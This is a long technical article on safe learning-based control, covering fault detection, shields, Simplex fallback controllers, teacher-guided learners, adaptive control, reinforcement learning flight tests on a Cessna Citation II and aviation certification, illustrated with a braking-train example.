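The estimates of when the change happened are accurate, but the alarms come late. The alarm triggers only when the frequency over the whole record rises above 0.4, so a longer record of normal operation makes detection slower. After n observations at 0.3, a jump to 0.7 triggers the alarm about n/3 observations later, which is 167 for n = 500 and 33 for n = 100. After 10,000 uneventful observations, the delay would be about 3,300. A rise to 0.4 may never trigger the alarm, because the overall frequency approaches 0.4 from below.

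When the detector used only the latest 500 observations, it caught the change to 0.4 it had missed before, raising an alarm at observation 924. With narrower starting ranges, it caught the short-lived jump to 0.7 but still missed the return to 0.3. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms on a sequence in which nothing changed.

For the train, each observation is one approach to a station, so a delay of 190 observations means 190 approaches. This is fast enough to detect worn brakes or the start of autumn leaf fall, but too slow to detect a wet patch ahead.

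### How control hides a fault

Feedback can hide a fault by correcting the deviations that would reveal it. Suppose a train controller is trying to slow the train at 0.4 m/s². With a brake gain of 0.8, it commands −0.5. If the gain drops to 0.6, the train slows less than planned, so the controller strengthens the command to −0.67 and restores the deceleration to 0.4 m/s². To a monitor that reads only the speed, the stop looks normal. The fault becomes visible when the train needs more braking than the brakes can deliver, which is likely to be in an emergency.

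The monitor therefore has to compare the response with the actual command. For a command of −0.67, the old model predicts −0.53 m/s², so a measurement of −0.40 m/s² leaves a residual of 0.13 m/s².

An estimator that keeps adapting can also hide a fault when the residual uses the latest model, because a slow change then goes into the model instead of the residual. Suppose the gain falls by 0.001 in each cycle of full braking and the forgetting factor is 0.98. The estimate then lags by about 0.05, which is below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.1, so S usually falls back to zero. After 200 such cycles, or eight stops, the gain is down to 0.6, probably without an alarm. A second residual, calculated with a fixed model, would by then average 0.2. It would also react to ordinary wear that the shield has already allowed for, so engineers have to decide how much change from the fixed model is acceptable.

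### Checking the learning process

A learner can fail even when the plant has not changed, for instance because it has too little data to evaluate its policy. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho propose runtime monitors for three properties of learning: how well the learner has learned its environment, how far its policy is from the best one, and how long it will need to evaluate a new policy.

All three use the value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state. To assess how much the learner has learned about its environment, the monitor counts the observed transitions and rewards and uses them to make its own estimate of the value function. It then calculates the bias and standard deviation in this estimate due to limited data. In the paper's example, the property holds when the bias is below 5% of the value and the standard deviation below 2% in every state. Chance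 can make the learner's values look settled too early, so checking only whether they have stopped changing would be simpler but less reliable.

The monitor measures how close the current policy is to the best one by dividing the current policy's value by an estimate of the best achievable value. To make this estimate, it uses 5% of the data to find a promising policy and the other 95% to evaluate it, because using the same data for both would favour actions that look good by luck. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio must have a lower end of at least 50% and an upper end of at least 70%.

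The third monitor predicts learning time from the learner's own settings. In the example, each full update shrinks the remaining change in the value estimates to at most 0.625 of its previous size. The largest possible change is 6, so the remaining change falls below the target of 0.05 after about ten updates. The monitor converts this number of updates into a number of transitions by estimating how long the system takes to return to each state.

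Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho illustrate the monitors with a fictional scheduler that sends a police car to one of three areas for each of six hourly shifts. The first two properties changed from violated to satisfied as data accumulated. For a new reward, the third monitor predicted that the simulated learner would need 62 transitions, but the learner needed about 30. The example has only 18 states and uses thresholds chosen for illustration. The method does not yet cover systems with continuous states and actions, such as trains.

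These monitors conflict with a shield because the bias and standard deviation can be calculated only after the learner has tried every action in every state, and a shield blocks some of those actions. Unless the monitor left out the blocked actions, its verdict would stay "unverified" forever.

A change in the plant also invalidates the monitor's counts, because they mix data from before and after the change. Until it has new estimates, the monitor can give only a worst-case learning time. If it ignores only state-action pairs that occur in fewer than 1% of transitions, the learning time in the example rises from 62 transitions to more than 1,000. None of the three properties concerns safety, so a learner that knows its environment well and has nearly the best policy may still exceed the limit if its reward favours speed.

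### Switching to a fallback controller

The usual response to an alarm is the Simplex pattern, in which a monitor switches from an unverified high-performance controller to a simpler safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the pattern's original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it runs. Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

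*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a controller can share design faults, and that learned components are prone to them. The fallback should therefore work differently from the learner rather than be a second copy of it. The train's full braking meets this requirement because it involves no learning.

Simplex also needs a rule for returning control to the learner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. This rule is enough if the learner only proposed a bad action. But if the plant has changed, the train may be stable at 5 m/s while the shield still uses dry-rail bounds, so the software should also replace those bounds before the learner resumes.

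The safety argument for the fallback holds inside a region of attraction, the set of states from which the safe controller brings the plant back under control. Engineers calculate this region from a plant model. The argument still holds if only the learner fails, whatever it did, but a change in the plant also changes the region. On the dry rail, the region includes a train travelling at 20 m/s, 300 m from the limit. With a gain of 0.6, a train at that speed must be at least 333 m away. The fault that triggers the switch then also invalidates the fallback's safety argument. The adaptive Simplex of Maderbacher and colleagues has the same weakness because it enlarges the region using a fixed plant model.

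Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address part of this problem for path-following mobile robots. They prepare several safe controllers and identify the system's behaviour before deployment. During operation, the software constructs a safe region of attraction for the current context and can switch between the safe controllers to improve recovery. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the architecture also protected it from a controller trained to imitate examples.

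For the train, this would mean separate regions for dry and wet rails. Recognising the wet rail helps if the train is still more than 333 m away. A train that enters the wet stretch at 300 m is already outside the wet-rail region, and no fallback controller can increase its braking capacity.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes Simplex as combining known failures and calibrated thresholds from earlier testing with monitors and constraints from earlier verification. A plant that testing never covered can therefore make the threshold and the fallback wrong at the same time.

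### A teacher that corrects the learner

*Runtime Learning Machine*, a submission to the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference, uses the fallback as a teacher, so the learner gains from its interventions, unlike in an ordinary Simplex system. The learner controls the machine inside a safety envelope, an ellipsoid of states within the safe set. When the state leaves the envelope, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps and steers the machine towards a point inside it.

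The teacher calculates a new controller for each intervention. It linearizes the known physics around the latest measured state, then solves a set of matrix inequalities for a control rule that keeps the machine within the safe set. This takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. The software stores the teacher's action and its reward in the learner's training data in place of the learner's unsafe action, whereas the shields of Feng and colleagues store the action the learner proposed.

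The new linear model reflects the machine's present state, such as a robot's posture, but not whether a motor has weakened. The effect of a weakened motor falls under the model mismatch, the part of the machine's response that the physics does not explain. The safety theorem assumes that this mismatch varies gradually between nearby states, within a known limit, and that the computer, sensors and mechanical parts work correctly.

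The first tests used a simulated cart-pole, with friction outside the range used in training and random disturbances that altered the learner's commands. According to the plots, the version with the teacher always stayed in the safe set, while two safe-learning methods and their Simplex versions did not. When the experimenters switched the teacher off in episode 5, the learner kept the cart-pole in the safe set from ten random starting states. By episode 20, it also stayed within the smaller envelope.

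The next test used a real A1 four-legged robot. The learner had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. The safe set allowed the speed to deviate by up to 0.3 m/s and the body height by up to 0.15 m. The robot exceeded these limits when it used a policy transferred directly from the simulator, and also when the policy continued learning without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in every episode examined. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the learner could walk safely without the teacher.

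The robot also withstood combinations of kicks, side pushes, a dropped load of about 4 lb, disturbed commands and a real denial-of-service fault in its computing platform. The theorem does not cover the denial-of-service fault, because it assumes that the computer works. The robot's survival is evidence that the design has some margin, but the proof gives no reason to expect the same result next time. The paper also reports successful tests on a second quadruped, the Go2, and on a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions.

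Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) developed this design further in *Real-DRL*. The teacher takes over before the state reaches the edge of the safe set, to allow for delays in computing and in the motors. The learner keeps the teacher's examples in a separate store and draws more of its training data from that store when the machine is closer to danger.

Their proof shows how much change in the plant the teacher can tolerate. Let V be the squared distance from the teacher's goal, scaled so that V = 1 at the edge of the region the proof covers. At each step,

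V(t + 1) < αV(t) + (1 + 1/φ)κ,

where α < 1 describes how strongly the controller pulls towards its goal, φ > 0 is a design constant and κ limits the squared size of the mismatch. With α = 0.9 and φ = 1, V eventually falls below any value above 20κ. The state must also return to the learner's region. If this requires V < 0.36, as it does for one permitted choice of the other settings, κ must be below 0.018. The mismatch may then move the state in one step by at most 13% of the distance from the goal to the edge. A larger change in the plant invalidates the proof.

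Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed limit on the mismatch may not hold in a snow squall or natural disaster. Their system therefore estimates the mismatch during operation and calculates extra actions to compensate for it. This lets it detect when the assumption has failed, which an ordinary Simplex system does not do, but compensation requires motors or brakes that can supply the extra force.

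They also simulated a quadruped that walks from flat ground onto uneven terrain with unexpected ice, a direct test of a fallback in a changed plant. The results are for models after 4,500 training episodes:

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL, safe learning only | fell | 0 | – |
| Phy-DRL, safe learning only | collided | 1 | – |
| Runtime assurance, a Simplex extension | fell | 2 | – |
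| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – |
| Teacher alone | succeeded | 4 | 55.5 s |
| Learner and teacher | succeeded | 4 | 45.3 s |

Both Simplex designs failed even though each had a fallback. The teacher succeeded on its own, so its recalculated controller probably accounts for most of the gain in safety. The learner made the robot faster and reduced its energy use by 19%. The table reports only one outcome for each method, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

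### Pulling the plant back to the model

An adaptive inner loop leaves the learned policy in control and tries to cancel the change in the plant. In the design of Annaswamy and colleagues, reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation on a reference model. During operation, the inner loop measures the difference e between the real plant and the reference model, and uses it to adjust the parameters that turn the policy's requests into commands. The basic adaptive law is

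dΘ̂/dt = −ΓBᵀPeΦᵀ,

where Θ̂ is the matrix of estimated parameters, Φ contains the measured signals, B describes how commands act on the plant, and Γ and P are matrices that set the speed and direction of the adjustment. The paper's own method adds momentum, so that each adjustment also depends on earlier ones. This can speed up convergence.

For the train, the inner loop would multiply each request by 0.8 divided by the estimated gain. After the gain has dropped to 0.6 and the estimate has caught up, a request of −0.5 becomes a command of −0.67. The train slows at 0.4 m/s², just as it did in training, so the policy does not have to relearn anything. This correction masks the fault, but a monitor can treat the multiplier's rise from 1 to 1.33 as a warning, although the estimate is reliable only if the commands have varied enough.

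The correction turns a request of −0.75 into full braking, so it cannot fully compensate for stronger requests. A request of −1 is meant to produce 0.8 m/s² but produces 0.6. Annaswamy and colleagues extend their theory to commands with a maximum size, but they guarantee that the state stays bounded only if the plant and the parameter estimates start within a limited region. A sudden fault effectively restarts the system with a large parameter error, possibly outside that region.

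The argument also requires measurements of the whole state and a change that fits the assumed parameters. Under those conditions it handles a weakened brake better than an unchanged Simplex fallback does, because the theorem allows for unknown parameters. But it guarantees only stability, which doesn't ensure that the train stops within the available track. The reference train stops from 20 m/s in 250 m, so with 300 m of track the real train can travel at most 50 m farther. On the wet rail it travels 83 m farther, so it passes the limit even though the difference is bounded.

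## Flight tests of an online learning controller, and certification

Few of the methods described so far have controlled a full-size machine. Between November 2022 and December 2023, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) tested one form of online learning on a Cessna Citation II research aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) calls the flights the world's first demonstration of an online reinforcement learning flight controller on an aircraft in CS-25, the European certification category for large aircraft.

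In each trial, the controller had to follow an automatically generated command for how fast the aircraft should pitch or roll. It controlled only one axis at a time, using the elevator for pitch or the ailerons and rudder for roll. After each trial, engineers erased everything it had learned, so it had to learn to control the aircraft again in the next one.

### A local model, a cost and a policy

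The method is called incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), and *Incremental approximate dynamic programming for nonlinear flight control design* had earlier applied it to an F-16. It relies on a model of small changes. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, write this model as

Δx_{t+1} ≈ F Δx_t + G Δδ_t,

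where Δ means the change since the previous step. For pitch, the state x consists of the pitch rate and the angle at which the air meets the wing, and δ is the elevator deflection. F describes how the current motion continues, and G describes what a change in elevator deflection does to it. An aircraft is nonlinear, but over a short enough step a linear model is accurate. Working with changes also makes the model less sensitive to constant sensor errors. The pitch model has six unknown numbers and the roll model has 15.

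The cost of one step is

c = (y − r)ᵀQ(y − r) + δᵀRδ,

where y is the measured rate and r is the commanded one. In pitch, the weight Q on tracking errors is 50 and the weight R on elevator deflection is 1. The controller tries to minimise the cost-to-go, which is the sum of all future costs, with each further step discounted by a factor γ. It assumes that the cost-to-go has the quadratic form XᵀPX, where X is the state extended by the reference command. The matrix P has few entries, so it takes much less data to learn than a neural network.

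Three processes share the work:

1. Recursive least squares with forgetting updates F and G 1,000 times a second.
2. Policy evaluation runs 20 times a second. It fits P to a window of recent data so that each state's cost-to-go equals the cost of one step plus γ times the cost-to-go of the predicted next state.
3. Policy improvement calculates the next command 1,000 times a second by minimising the predicted cost: Δδ = −(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹ (Rδ + γGᵀP(X + FΔX)), where δ is the previous deflection.

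With γ = 0.4, a cost five steps ahead has 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Konatala and colleagues use discounting partly to make the cost-to-go less sensitive to model errors, but it also makes the controller short-sighted.

At 1,000 cycles a second, the flight computer has at most one millisecond for each step. Most of the runtime checks described earlier would miss that deadline at their reported speeds.

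The estimator's memory is also short. It covers about 246 samples, or a quarter of a second, in pitch (forgetting factor 0.99593) and about 219 samples in roll (0.99544). A measurement one second old has less than 2% of the weight of the newest one. The elevator position sensor takes only 100 readings a second, so the pitch model depends mainly on the latest 25 or so readings. The airflow angle readings arrive about 100 milliseconds late, which is 40% of the estimator's memory.

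### Twenty seconds to identify the aircraft

The estimator needs varied commands, so the trials began with an identification phase of 20 to 25 seconds without feedback control. In the first successful trial, this phase lasted 20 seconds and the elevator followed a 3211 signal, a series of alternating steps lasting three, two, one and one units of time. The software then froze F and G. The controller flew the aircraft with this model for the next 40 seconds, and during the last five seconds it fitted P to 20 seconds of data. It then froze P and followed pitch commands for another 40 seconds, with decent tracking and slight elevator oscillations.

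Konatala and colleagues call this sequential learning. The policy no longer changes by the time the controller faces its final task. In continuous learning, identification also comes first, but F, G and P keep changing during flight, so only this version is an adaptive learning controller in the full sense.

The published list contains 36 trials:

| Campaign | Trials | Met the specification | Did not | Failures |
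|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Two pitch trials with an inverted model, two roll trials that lost level flight during learning |
| August 2023 | 13 | 12 | 1 | A roll trial with too little time to train the controller |
| December 2023 | 15 | 13 | 2 | Two roll trials in which the flaps moved to 40° during learning |
| Total | 36 | 29 | 7 | |

The papers give no numerical pass mark for these outcomes. For example, the first trial counts as a success even though its response oscillated.

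Half of the ten sequential trials failed, whereas all 11 trials with continuous learning in August 2023 succeeded. Continuous learning probably helped, because it can correct a bad estimate instead of freezing it. But the engineers also changed the identification manoeuvres between the campaigns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continuous learning.

### An elevator model with the wrong sign

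The most serious failures were the two pitch trials in November 2022. A positive elevator deflection on this aircraft should lower the nose, so the entries of G should be negative. In both trials, recursive least squares estimated the wrong sign, and the software froze the model in that state. The controller then first pitched the aircraft opposite to the command, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of its normal flight condition.

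The formula for Δδ shows why reversing the sign of G is so dangerous. G appears twice in the first bracket, where its sign cancels, but only once in the term that responds to the state, so the reversed sign reverses the controller's response without weakening it. Each wrong command increases the error, which leads to a stronger wrong command. P was also faulty, because with the inverted model it was no longer positive definite, as it must be for the predicted cost-to-go never to be negative.

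Konatala and colleagues found that the parameters became unstable after the 3211 signal ended. They suspect sensor noise and delays, which an estimator running at 1,000 Hz is sensitive to. The estimator's short memory may also have contributed. If the November flights used the published forgetting factor, the frozen parameter values depended almost entirely on the last second of the identification phase. By then the elevator may have been moving too little for the estimator to separate its effect from noise.

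Two proposed remedies are to run the estimator more slowly or to penalise estimates with the wrong sign. At 100 Hz, the same forgetting factor would give a memory of 2.5 seconds. Estimates of G also varied a lot during continuous learning, but the controller still flew the aircraft. One likely reason is that a wrong command moves the elevator, and the aircraft's response then gives the estimator the data it lacked.

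### Failures in roll

Without correction, this aircraft slowly rolls away from level flight, which limits the time available for identification. In the two failed roll trials of November 2022, the 3211 signal on the ailerons did not produce a symmetric response, and the aircraft left level flight before the controller's parameters had converged.

For the August flights, the engineers replaced the signal with doublets, which move the ailerons one way and then equally far the other, and shortened both learning phases. The aircraft stayed level during identification, but in the first roll trial the software froze P too early and the controller steered away from level flight. The engineers used continuous learning for all later roll trials.

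The two failures of December 2023 happened even though the controller was still learning. In both trials, the pilots moved the flaps, surfaces that extend from the wings for slow flight, from 0° to 15°, then to 40°, and back in the same steps. Extending the flaps changes the aerodynamics. Konatala and colleagues list both trials as failures but give no cause.

In other trials, the controller passed twice with the flaps already at 40° when it started learning, although its tracking oscillated slightly. It passed three times when the flaps moved to 15° and back during learning, and once when the landing gear went down and up. It failed only when there was a large change during learning, and it failed on both attempts.

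One possible cause is that the two parts of the learner adapt at different speeds. The estimator discards data from the previous flap setting within a second, but if policy evaluation still used a 20-second window, P would have reflected a mixture of flap settings for much longer. The published results neither confirm nor rule this out.

Konatala and colleagues say the flights validated the requirement to adapt to different aircraft configurations. As evidence for configuration changes during learning, they show one of the 15° flap trials, in which the flap movement had no visible effect on tracking. The evidence supports a narrower claim that excludes flap changes to 40° during learning.

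### What the engineers checked before take-off

The controller started each trial without a model of the aircraft, but its designers used a detailed simulation of the same Citation to tune the forgetting factor, γ and the cost weights. The term "model-free" therefore applies to the controller in flight, not to its design.

The reported simulations covered airspeeds of 85, 95 and 105 m/s at an altitude of 2,000 m. Tracking errors were larger at low speed, so the engineers made Q depend on dynamic pressure, which combines airspeed and air density. The flight trials took place at 91 to 106 m/s and at altitudes up to 3,650 m.

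The engineers also varied γ and Q by 10% and the forgetting factor by 1%, and performance changed smoothly. Even 1% is a wide range for the forgetting factor. At the lower end, the pitch estimator's memory is about 71 samples, and at the upper end, the factor exceeds 1 and the estimator no longer discounts old data.

To test robustness, the engineers used a genetic algorithm to search for the simulated aircraft properties that made tracking worst. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging candidates. It could change the control surfaces' effectiveness and the aerodynamic damping by 10% each, the moments of inertia by 5% to 10%, and the centre of gravity by a few centimetres. The engineers then adjusted Q to improve tracking on the worst aircraft found.

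Such a search can reveal a weakness but, unlike model checking of a fixed model, cannot prove that none remains. The search also varied the aircraft, whereas the inverted-model failures came from errors in the estimate. Konatala and colleagues acknowledge that without accurate sensor models, they had difficulty testing the effects of sensor noise and delay in simulation.

The team had planned to run the flight computer against a real-time simulation of the aircraft, but the simulation was not available in a compatible form. Instead, they connected the computer to the real aircraft on the ground and checked the sensor signals and the signs of the commands. In flight, they cleared the software in stages, first running only the estimator, then adding controller training, and finally letting the controller follow its commands.

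### What people watched in flight

During the trials, an engineer could follow a display that compared the aircraft's measured state with the model's predictions, and the engineers could intervene if the model looked faulty. The display, which Konatala and colleagues call a watchdog, does part of the job of a model monitor, but it has no formal threshold and takes no action itself.

The comparison is also weak evidence that G is correct. At 1,000 Hz, each prediction covers only the next millisecond, and the aircraft's motion hardly changes in that time, so even a model with the wrong sign may predict the next measurement well.

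The papers do not describe a controller monitor that tested each command before it reached the control surfaces, or an automatic switch to a fallback controller. They also give no bounds on the error in F and G. The watchdog could therefore detect a wrong prediction, but could not determine which commands remained safe despite the uncertainty.

Two simple tests would have caught the inverted models before the controller used them. The first checks that the elevator's estimated effect on the pitch rate is negative, and the second checks that P is positive definite. Both take little computation, but the first requires some prior knowledge of the aircraft, which the method is designed to do without. Konatala and colleagues suggest monitoring P and the estimator's covariance matrix in the same way as the predictions.

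### Requirements left untested

The engineers wrote 15 requirements for the controller and did not test four of them:

| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Disturbance rejection | Learning in turbulence and wind |
| Controller response | Steady-state error, rise time and overshoot |
| Fault tolerance | Adaptation after an engine failure |
| Handling qualities | A quantitative assessment of how well the aircraft handles |

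Fault tolerance is the most important omission, because the controller was developed to recover from unexpected faults. Moving the flaps or landing gear is an indirect substitute for a fault. It changes the aircraft in a way its manufacturer intended, while a stuck rudder or a failed engine may also reduce what the controls can do.

No later flight of the iADP controller appears to have been published. Student theses at TU Delft have continued related work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control* states that a related online method can adapt to sudden changes but cannot guarantee safety. The thesis adds a safety layer meant to keep the aircraft within a predetermined flight envelope, and tests it in a simulation of the Citation II. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, from March 2026, combines a policy trained beforehand with one that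 adapts online.

### Earlier adaptive controllers

Adaptive flight control is much older than these trials. In the 1960s, NASA flew the X-15 rocket plane with the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains (how strongly the controls respond to an error) without reinforcement learning. It raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, so that the aircraft would respond well in both thin and dense air.

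On 15 November 1967, an X-15 with this system entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a steep dive, where a sustained oscillation kept the MH-96 from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The gain that had suited thin air became dangerously high, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. An earlier electrical disturbance and Adams's misreading of an instrument also contributed to the accident.

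From 2006 to 2008, NASA tested a controller with a neural network that learned in flight. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the project raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009, NASA started a new project to develop simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify thoroughly. Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to flight control since the early 2000s, but Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) note in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* that those researchers had validated it only on models of aircraft.

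### Certification of systems that learn in service

Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no adaptive flight control system had received FAA certification for use in US national airspace. They say the obstacles include undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap offers a clearer path for AI that stays fixed in service. Unmanned Airspace reported that in-service monitoring of an accepted system becomes part of the aircraft's continuing safety programme, and that designers may record operational data for further training. Such training can improve a system between versions, but it would not help an aircraft that has to adapt within seconds of a fault. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that AI systems that learn in service may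 perform worse as they adapt, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile".

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA would later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

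The iADP controller falls outside the 2025 proposal because it uses reinforcement learning. It also moves the control surfaces without a person approving each command, which goes beyond assistance or teamwork. Having an engineer monitor a display would not be enough either. In a 2026 paper for a regional aviation meeting, EASA states that simply placing a person "in the loop" is insufficient and asks for a clear and workable human role, including alerts, override and recovery.

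ASTM International's F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function that engineers cannot assure by conventional means. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and its 2021 revision covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard applies the Simplex pattern to aviation, with a recovery function that takes over if the aircraft approaches a predefined limit. The safety case depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so the untrusted controller may in principle keep learning.

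F3269 is an industry standard, so a regulator still has to accept its use for a particular aircraft. A conventional controller could plausibly serve as the recovery function for the Citation in normal condition. But DLR and TU Delft developed the learner for faults, and a fault could invalidate the conventional controller's safety argument, as the wet rail did for the train's fallback.

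## What the guarantees assume and what they leave out

Every guarantee described so far is conditional, whether the machine is a train, an aircraft or a walking robot. If

1. the plant belongs to the model class throughout the run,
2. the noise behaves as assumed,
3. the software measures the state accurately enough, and
4. at the start, some action is safe for every plant that the software considers possible,

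then the safety property holds, either always or with at least a stated probability.

The guarantees assume accurate measurement, which is easy to overlook. The theorem of Feng and colleagues assumes a state mapping, a function that converts the real state of the world into the numbers in the model. On a real train, this mapping depends on speedometers, trackside beacons and the software that combines their readings.

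The stated probability applies only if the conditions hold. Suppose a shield has a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model class leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be just over 1%, and tightening the statistics would barely change it. Engineers therefore need to understand the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* argues that models learned from data have to be understandable because otherwise nobody can tell which safety properties the system ensures.

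### Which conditions data can test

The easiest condition to check is that a safe action exists at the start. Before the machine moves, the software evaluates the invariant using the measured state and the current bounds, so the result is only as reliable as those inputs.

Data can also show that a plant is outside the model class. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, asked whether a model with noise and bounded errors could have produced the recorded data. If not, either the model or the assumed limits are wrong. But generous limits make a model hard to refute. Suppose a model says that full braking slows the train at 0.8 m/s², and the engineers allow for noise of up to 0.5 m/s² although the sensor is never off by more than 0.2 m/s². If the brakes weaken and slow the train at only 0.5 m/s², every reading still fits the model.

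A bound with an error probability of 10⁻⁷ depends on assumptions about extreme noise, which are the hardest noise assumptions to test. Showing with 95% confidence that readings exceed a given limit less than once in ten million requires about 30 million independent readings, with none above the limit. Collecting them at one reading per second takes almost a year.

Some measurement errors cannot be detected from the data the monitors use. Suppose a misplaced beacon causes the software to place the train 30 m behind its true position. The measured speed, acceleration and distance travelled are all correct, so the estimator and the model monitor, which depend only on changes in position, detect nothing. The shield keeps the calculated position short of the limit, but the real train may stop up to 30 m beyond it. A second position sensor that did not rely on the same beacon would reveal the error.

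No data can show that the plant will stay in the model class for the rest of the run, because a monitor can detect a change only after it happens.

### Why some prior knowledge is indispensable

A better learning algorithm cannot remove the need for assumptions. Take a plant whose next state is

x + 1 + b·u,

where the controller chooses u from −1, 0 and 1, and b is either 2 or −2. Safety requires x ≤ 0, and the plant starts at x = 0. It drifts towards danger by one unit per cycle. The controller can push it back, but does not know which command pushes which way.

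| First action | Next state if b = 2 | Next state if b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | −1 | 3 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u = 1 | 3 | −1 |

No action is safe for both plants, and choosing at random does not solve the problem. Suppose the controller chooses u = −1 with probability p and u = 1 with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − p if b = 2 and 1 − q if b = −2. These probabilities add up to 2 − p − q, which is at least 1 because p + q cannot exceed 1. So the controller fails on at least one of the plants with probability one half or more.

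The proof applies to every learner, because every learner must choose an action before it has any data. A designer who is 99.9% sure that b = 2 can choose u = −1 and call the risk 0.1%, but this figure expresses the designer's confidence, and if b is actually −2, the action is certain to fail.

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, make the same point about plants whose next state is ax + bu plus noise. If a and b could be anything, no first action is guaranteed to be safe. They therefore assume known ranges for both numbers and an initial controller known to keep the plant within its limits with a small margin. These assumptions are close to minimal, because safe learning is impossible if nobody can identify a safe controller. To their knowledge, no one had worked out exactly how much prior information is needed.

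In a simpler setting, an algorithm can decide whether the prior knowledge is enough to identify the plant safely. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) considers a linear plant with n state variables, no noise and no control input. The learner repeatedly chooses a starting state and observes one step. Given a set of possible plants defined by linear inequalities, the algorithm either identifies the true plant in at most n safe experiments or proves that no sequence of safe experiments could.

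A controller that doesn't know which direction its actions push the plant can learn this safely if it has enough room to experiment. If the example plant starts at x = −3, the action u = 1 leads to 0 or −4. Both are safe, and the controller can learn b from the result. But if the controller first waits for one cycle, x rises to −2, and from there a push in either direction could take it to 1, which is unsafe. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the drift alone will carry the plant past 0.

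Control theorists have long had methods for plants whose control direction is unknown. The survey *Funnel control* (2023) describes feedback with a gain such as k² cos k. As k grows, the gain alternates between positive and negative with increasing magnitude until the controller has pushed hard enough in the right direction. The plant eventually settles, but it may move the wrong way first.

*Proxy Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a safety method on this idea. In simulation, the method keeps a ship's heading within 20° of zero while the target heading swings 30° to either side, even though the direction and strength of the control's effect are unknown. This does not contradict the proof, because the ship starts inside its safe range and the controller can correct itself continuously, whereas the plant in the example starts at the edge and must carry out each action for a whole cycle.

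The direction can also change during operation. *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that such a change can cause significant damage, and that swinging gains can perform poorly when it happens. In the Cessna flights, an error in the estimated direction was enough to make the controller pitch the aircraft the wrong way, although the elevator itself had not changed.

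### Why data can refute a model but not confirm it

Suppose the train has never gone faster than 20 m/s, and all its measurements are perfect. In one model, full braking slows the train at 0.8 m/s² at any speed. In another, full braking slows it at 0.8 m/s² up to 20 m/s but at only 0.3 m/s² above that. Both models predict every past reading exactly, so no statistical test can distinguish them, however long the record. From 25 m/s, the stopping distance is 391 m under the first model and 625 m under the second.

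Prajna (2003), in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation*, calls the term "model validation" a misnomer because data can only invalidate a model. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation Illustrated with Earthquake Phenomenology* (2007) makes the same point about statistical tests, which can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it but never prove it, although trust in a model can grow as it survives more tests. How far that trust extends depends on what the tests covered. For example, ten thousand stops from 20 m/s are good evidence about the next stop from that speed but weak evidence about a stop from 25 m/s.

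A shield whose candidates include both train models requires 625 m at 25 m/s, and the train stops in time under either model. If the second model is left out, the omission cannot be detected from the data until the train goes faster.

### The reply from smoothness and physical limits

Engineers can object that real brakes rarely behave like the second model. If the braking rate changes by at most 0.02 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed, it is at least 0.7 m/s² at 25 m/s, and the train stops within 401 m. Under this assumption, measurements at lower speeds limit what the braking rate can be at higher speeds, and the required distance is only 10 m longer than if the brakes worked equally well at every speed.

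But the figure of 0.02 is an assumption about speeds the train has not reached. The measurements up to 20 m/s are consistent with a limit of 0 or any larger limit. Data can show that a quantity sometimes changes at a certain rate, but not that it never changes faster. Some physical changes are also abrupt, such as the loss of grip when a wheel starts to slide.

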